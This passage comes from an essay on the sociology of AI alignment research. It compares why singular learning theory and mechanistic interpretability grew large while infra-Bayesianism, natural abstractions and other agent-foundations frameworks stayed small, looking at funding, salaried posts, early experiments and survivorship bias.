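The textbook was therefore not enough, which fits the view that textbooks don't create communities by themselves. But it probably made the later steps faster. When Murfet's group arrived, the main theorems had been proved and published, the definitions had settled, and nobody had to ask Watanabe which version was current. Infra-Bayesianism's founders had to prove and publish their theorems and settle their definitions while trying to attract readers.

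Most of the money came after people had taken an interest. Timaeus noted that its first two papers were mostly or entirely finished before it launched. In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and other leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years (*Resolution*). Coefficient Giving has granted it up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The founder of an agency theory can't expect such a sum before showing that other people want to work on the theory.

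Smaller amounts of money came earlier and may have mattered more. The grant for Carroll's posts paid for an explanation of the theory when it had few readers in AI, and Murfet's salary didn't depend on whether anyone liked the theory. Everitt had a job at DeepMind, Russell was a professor, and Olah worked for Google and OpenAI. All of these people had a secure income before they had a community, while Wentworth began his programme on a short grant. A secure job doesn't guarantee a community, since MIRI's theorists had salaries and didn't gain one.

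Assistance games and singular learning theory had researchers in university posts from the start, but many academics took up mechanistic interpretability after it was popular. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two interpretability researchers, explained its appeal to academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." University posts helped mechanistic interpretability keep growing, but they can't have started it.

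The two cases that grew fastest both had experiments early on. This makes sense because an experiment lets people find out with little effort whether a subject interests them. The 2020 infra-Bayesian sequence didn't give readers that chance. With the local learning coefficient, a student can run the software before learning the algebraic geometry, or without ever learning it.

Timaeus wrote in its review of 2024 that until recently it hadn't been able to apply its research directly to safety, because it first had to check the basic science and make the methods work on larger models. Its staff and budget had grown anyway. A theory can evidently attract outsiders before it has proved useful for alignment, as long as it makes predictions they can check in the meantime. This weakens the argument that agency theories stay small because they haven't yet made AI safer, but it leaves open the objection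 that nobody can test them.

### Cases that break the pattern

Some frameworks have stayed small despite having several of the favourable features. Natural abstractions, which uses standard notation, is the clearest case. Heuristic arguments are another. ARC states many of its questions in ordinary probability and complexity theory, has salaried staff and has run a contest that drew nearly 200 proposals, but Shallow Review lists only five papers for 2025 and at most ten full-time equivalents.

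Causal abstraction, which checks whether a network implements a given causal model, takes much of its notation from Pearl and has supporters at several universities. Shallow Review lists three papers on it. Even causal incentives was small when the 2023 edition listed it as causal foundations, and it has had no separate entry since. Familiar notation and academic careers have made causal incentives less dependent on Everitt but have not made it large.

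Independence and size may therefore have different causes. Two or three people in permanent posts, each with students, can keep a framework going for decades even if it never grows quickly. Rapid growth seems to require work that hundreds of beginners can do without close supervision, and proving theorems is rarely work of that kind. In Shallow Review, no theory agenda with a staffing estimate has an upper limit above ten people, while all but one of the agendas that examine the inside of trained networks have an upper limit of at least 30. Singular learning theory began as pure mathematics but now appears in the second group because Lau and colleagues made its main quantity measurable.

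Not every theory can do this. The local learning coefficient describes networks that already exist, while much of agent foundations is about agents more capable than any that people can safely test. Researchers could run small experiments with infra-Bayesianism, and the bandit agent that Aryal and colleagues built is a start. Lorell's theorem about latents suggests another route, since it gave outsiders quick feedback, much as an experiment would.

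### The frameworks nobody remembers

All four comparison cases are successes, which biases the comparison. People write histories, tutorials and annual reviews about frameworks that last. A theory that had familiar notation, good software and a supportive professor but attracted nobody would be easy to overlook, because it would leave only a few papers and an abandoned web page.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 frameworks offered an easy first experiment and four of them gained a community. Another 20 offered none, and two of those gained a community. The success rate would be 10% in both groups, so offering an experiment would have made no difference. But someone who studied only the six successes would find that two thirds had offered an easy experiment, and might conclude that this was why they succeeded.

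Successful frameworks also gain advantages from their success. For example, UK AISI's list of research questions in learning theory puts questions about the local learning coefficient under "established subproblems", with citations to several groups. It puts Kosoy's question about a hypothesis language under new questions for which the institute knows of no prior work, although the same entry cites her. A newcomer who wants to build on existing results will probably choose the coefficient, which will then have even more results to build on.

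A fairer study would begin with every framework proposed in a given year, record its features at that time, and see which had outside authors five years later. The three editions of Arb Research's review could supply much of the list, but they begin in 2023. By then singular learning theory was already growing and mechanistic interpretability was large, so a study based on them would miss the early years of both.

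### Whether easy work displaces hard work

A large community isn't always good for a field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers. Transformer also reports that researchers in natural language processing complain about newcomers who ignore the existing literature and rediscover its methods. Google DeepMind has since scaled back some of its mechanistic interpretability work. If an easy first experiment attracts people whether or not the research is useful, popularity is a poor guide to which research deserves more effort. Wentworth's complaint about easy problems is similar.

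A beginner can estimate a language model's local learning coefficient in a few days but has no good way to know how accurate the estimate is. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that without known values to compare against, it can be difficult to tell whether an estimate has converged. The paper offers an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for models with two parameters.

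But easy work displaces hard work only if the same people or money would otherwise have gone to the hard work. Most people who try activation patching are programmers who would be unlikely to spend a year on infra-Bayesian physicalism instead. Displacement is more plausible among mentors and funders, whose time and budgets are limited. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Mentors who can supervise a quick experiment can take on more of these applicants than a founder who first has to teach them a new branch of mathematics.

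In singular learning theory, easy work such as running the software seems to have helped the harder mathematical work. Graziani's paper is pure algebraic geometry, and Cullen and colleagues' formula took far more mathematics to derive than the software takes to run. Some of these mathematicians might have studied the learning coefficient anyway, as Watanabe's students did for years, but its use in AI gave others a reason to.

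Resolution will be a larger test. Its founders believe that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and they want to pursue many kinds of theory at once. Their interests include agent foundations and heuristic arguments, and they plan to give some of their money to outside researchers. But they don't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and they acknowledge that they may recruit the same experienced researchers that other new groups need. For a founder like Kosoy, an organisation of that size could provide colleagues and money, or it could compete with her, at higher pay, for the few people able to join her.
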